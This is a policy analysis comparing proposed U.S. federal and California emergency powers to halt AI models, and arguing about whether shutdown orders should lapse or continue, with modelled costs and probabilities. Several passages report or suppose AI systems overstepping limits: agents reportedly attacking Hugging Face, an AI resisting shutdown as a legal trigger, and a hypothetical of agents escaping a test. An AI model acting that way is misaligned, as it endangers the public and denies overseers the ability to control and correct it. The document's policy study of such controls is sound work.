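Lawmakers proposed several emergency powers over AI in the second half of 2026, but none had become law by early December. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, with a Republican co-sponsor. This was days after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, described in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), dates from the same month, and LegiScan's *US HB9925*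 (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to let the government block unsafe models but had published no text, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which cites Reuters.

California's proposals are recommendations to legislators. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced them on 18 November. The governor had recently signed the state's laws on verification organisations and AI auditors, but the shutdown power and the cap on recursive self-improvement would need new legislation. The day after California's announcement, three members of Congress released an outline of a bill (Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,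 2026).

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Review | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill, not enacted) | A "covered incident", such as an AI system resisting shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the cybersecurity agency | No limit | Request to the secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Covers only firms with at least $500 million in revenue from systems that cost over $100 million in computing |
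| FRONTIER Act, July version (bill, not enacted) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days provisionally; 90 days for a final order, renewable on a fresh finding | Fast hearing, with the burden of proof on the secretary; then federal courts | Lighter standing duties for smaller developers, but orders can reach any frontier developer |
| Senate draft (no text) | A model that the government judges unsafe | Unspecified | Unspecified | Federal court | Covers only the most advanced models |
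| California (recommendations) | An emergency; separately, risk from recursive self-improvement | "The state"; office unspecified in the announcement | Unspecified in the announcement | Unspecified in the announcement | None announced; baseline standards would apply to all AI companies |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | "Serious and immediate danger" | Unspecified in the release | Unspecified in the release | Due process promised, without details | Covers frontier AI; no other protection in the release |

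The AI Kill Switch Act would make an order hard to end. The trigger for an order is that an incident has occurred, which remains true however safe the model later becomes. The company would have two days to ask the secretary to reconsider, and a request left unanswered for five days would count as refused. The company could not go to the appeals court after sixty days, so if it repaired its model in the fourth month, it would have no clear way to have the order lifted. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the secretary would have to report it to Congress. But information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might not be able to judge whether the order was still needed.

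The July version of the FRONTIER Act has most of the terms that the other texts lack. Each order must state what would end it, and the secretary must lift it once the company meets those conditions or the risk passes. A 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final one could last 135 days before anyone had to renew it. Trahan's summary mentions no limit on the number of renewals, and the official who imposed the order would also decide whether to renew it. Congress would get a copy of every order and a report twice a year.

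The bill also makes this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would remove one way to issue another order like the one in June, but the Commerce Department might still use export controls on other grounds, such as the fear of foreign military intelligence that it cited against Anthropic.

Private verifiers would help start these orders. The largest developers would have to retain one, and a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office that licenses verifiers would also advise the secretary on emergency orders. The same office would collect fees from large developers to cover some of its costs. This arrangement would not provide an independent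 decision on renewal, even if the office's advice were sound.

The FRONTIER Act sets its tiers by both revenue and spending on AI development. A developer reaches the "large" tier only with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, counted over three years. A new entrant that raised billions for training would therefore avoid the heavier duties until it passed the revenue threshold. Only the top tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, has to retain a verifier. Officials could raise the thresholds later. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would redefine each year which firms it covers. They would have to consider the burden on small businesses, but they could also bring in more entrants.

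California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would be harder to end than a shutdown order, because it would restrict a method of development rather than a single faulty model. The announcement, like Anthropic, defines recursive self-improvement narrowly, as a model designing its successor without human input. Anthropic says it has not reached that point, so the cap might restrict nobody at first and then bind the leading labs as they reached it. The proposals would also improve the evidence available at renewal. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours, compared with 15 days now. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra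 Pledges January Action* (2026).

A company could be under a federal order and a Californian one at once, and would need both governments to agree before it could switch its model back on. If each independently had a 30% chance of keeping an order it no longer needed, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on auditing and incident reporting, but its summary does not mention state shutdown orders. The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger rules.

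Few people outside the industry have asked for exit terms. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and nineteen other organisations wrote to the Senate with their minimum demands for an AI law (ARI 2026). They wanted binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further, but did not discuss how a restriction should end. They had good reason to concentrate on getting safeguards at all, but companies may then be the only ones to raise the question of expiry, and legislators may distrust it for that reason.

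### One 90-day order under two designs

Suppose a company's agents escape from a test, and the government orders the company to stop using them in research for 90 days. By day 70 the company has repaired the fault, and outside evaluators have tried 300 times to get the agents to escape, without success.

In one design, the order continues after day 90 unless the secretary revokes it. The company sends in its results, and the secretary's staff ask for more tests. The staff have no deadline, and the secretary knows that the press would report another escape but not a further delay. A rival that has taken some of the company's customers suggests the trials were too easy. On day 180 the order is still in force, although nobody has decided that the danger remains.

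In the other design, the order lapses on day 90 unless the secretary publishes evidence from the past month that the danger remains. The staff have to review the 300 trials before the deadline. If they agree with the rival that the trials were too easy, they can run harder ones and publish the results. If they find no evidence that the danger remains, the order ends without the secretary having to sign anything that might later look like a mistake.

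Some invented probabilities show how much this could matter. Under both designs, the secretary reviews the order every 90 days. After the danger has passed, the secretary revokes the continuing order at 20% of reviews, so it lasts another 90 ÷ 0.2 = 450 days on average. The secretary wrongly renews the expiring order at 30% of reviews and lets it lapse at the other 70%, so it lasts another 90 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 129 days on average.

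The case for expiry is weaker if the repair failed and the danger lasts a year. Suppose that at each of the four reviews, the secretary has a 5% chance of mistakenly revoking the continuing order, while the expiring order has a 10% chance of lapsing by mistake because it also ends if the staff miss a deadline.

| | Continues unless revoked | Lapses unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Danger passed before day 90: average time beyond day 90 | 360 days | 39 days |
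| Danger lasts a year: chance that the order ends too soon | 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% | 1 − 0.90⁴ = 34% |

If each unnecessary day costs $2 million, the expiring order saves about $640 million when the danger has passed. If the danger remains, the expiring order raises the chance of ending too soon by about 16 percentage points. If the two situations are equally likely, the expiring order is the better choice as long as ending too soon would do less than about $4 billion of harm on average ($640 million ÷ 0.16).

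### When a control ends too soon

Compared with the worst dangers people fear from AI, $4 billion is not much. A 1% chance of $500 billion in damage is an expected loss of $5 billion. On these figures, the government should prefer the order that continues.

Useful controls sometimes lapse by accident. After 2007 the United States required high-risk chemical plants, about 3,200 of them by 2023, to protect dangerous substances from terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme's legal authority expired. Federal inspectors could no longer enforce the rules, and plants could no longer use the programme to check staff against the terrorist watchlist. Congress also failed to renew Section 215 after it lapsed in 2020, even though each chamber voted for a version of the renewal.

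A company might also wait for a short order to expire instead of repairing its model. When Anthropic had to withdraw its best models in June with no end date, it sent engineers to Washington within two days. It might have moved as fast under a 90-day order, since it was losing customers, but a company with less to lose might not. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting a developer end an order early if it meets the stated conditions. The secretary could also renew the order after a new finding that the fault remained, so waiting would be risky.

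Most of the risk of an accidental lapse comes from the renewal procedure, which legislators can improve without giving up the end date. They could require officials to start the review a month early and allow one two-week extension if a court or panel needs more time. They should allow only one because Congress used repeated short extensions to postpone decisions on the PATRIOT Act. If officials find new evidence after a lapse, they should be able to issue a new order the same day. If these changes cut the chance of a mistaken lapse from 10% to 5% at each review, the two designs in the example would be equally likely to end too soon, and the expiring order would still end about 320 days earlier once the danger had passed.
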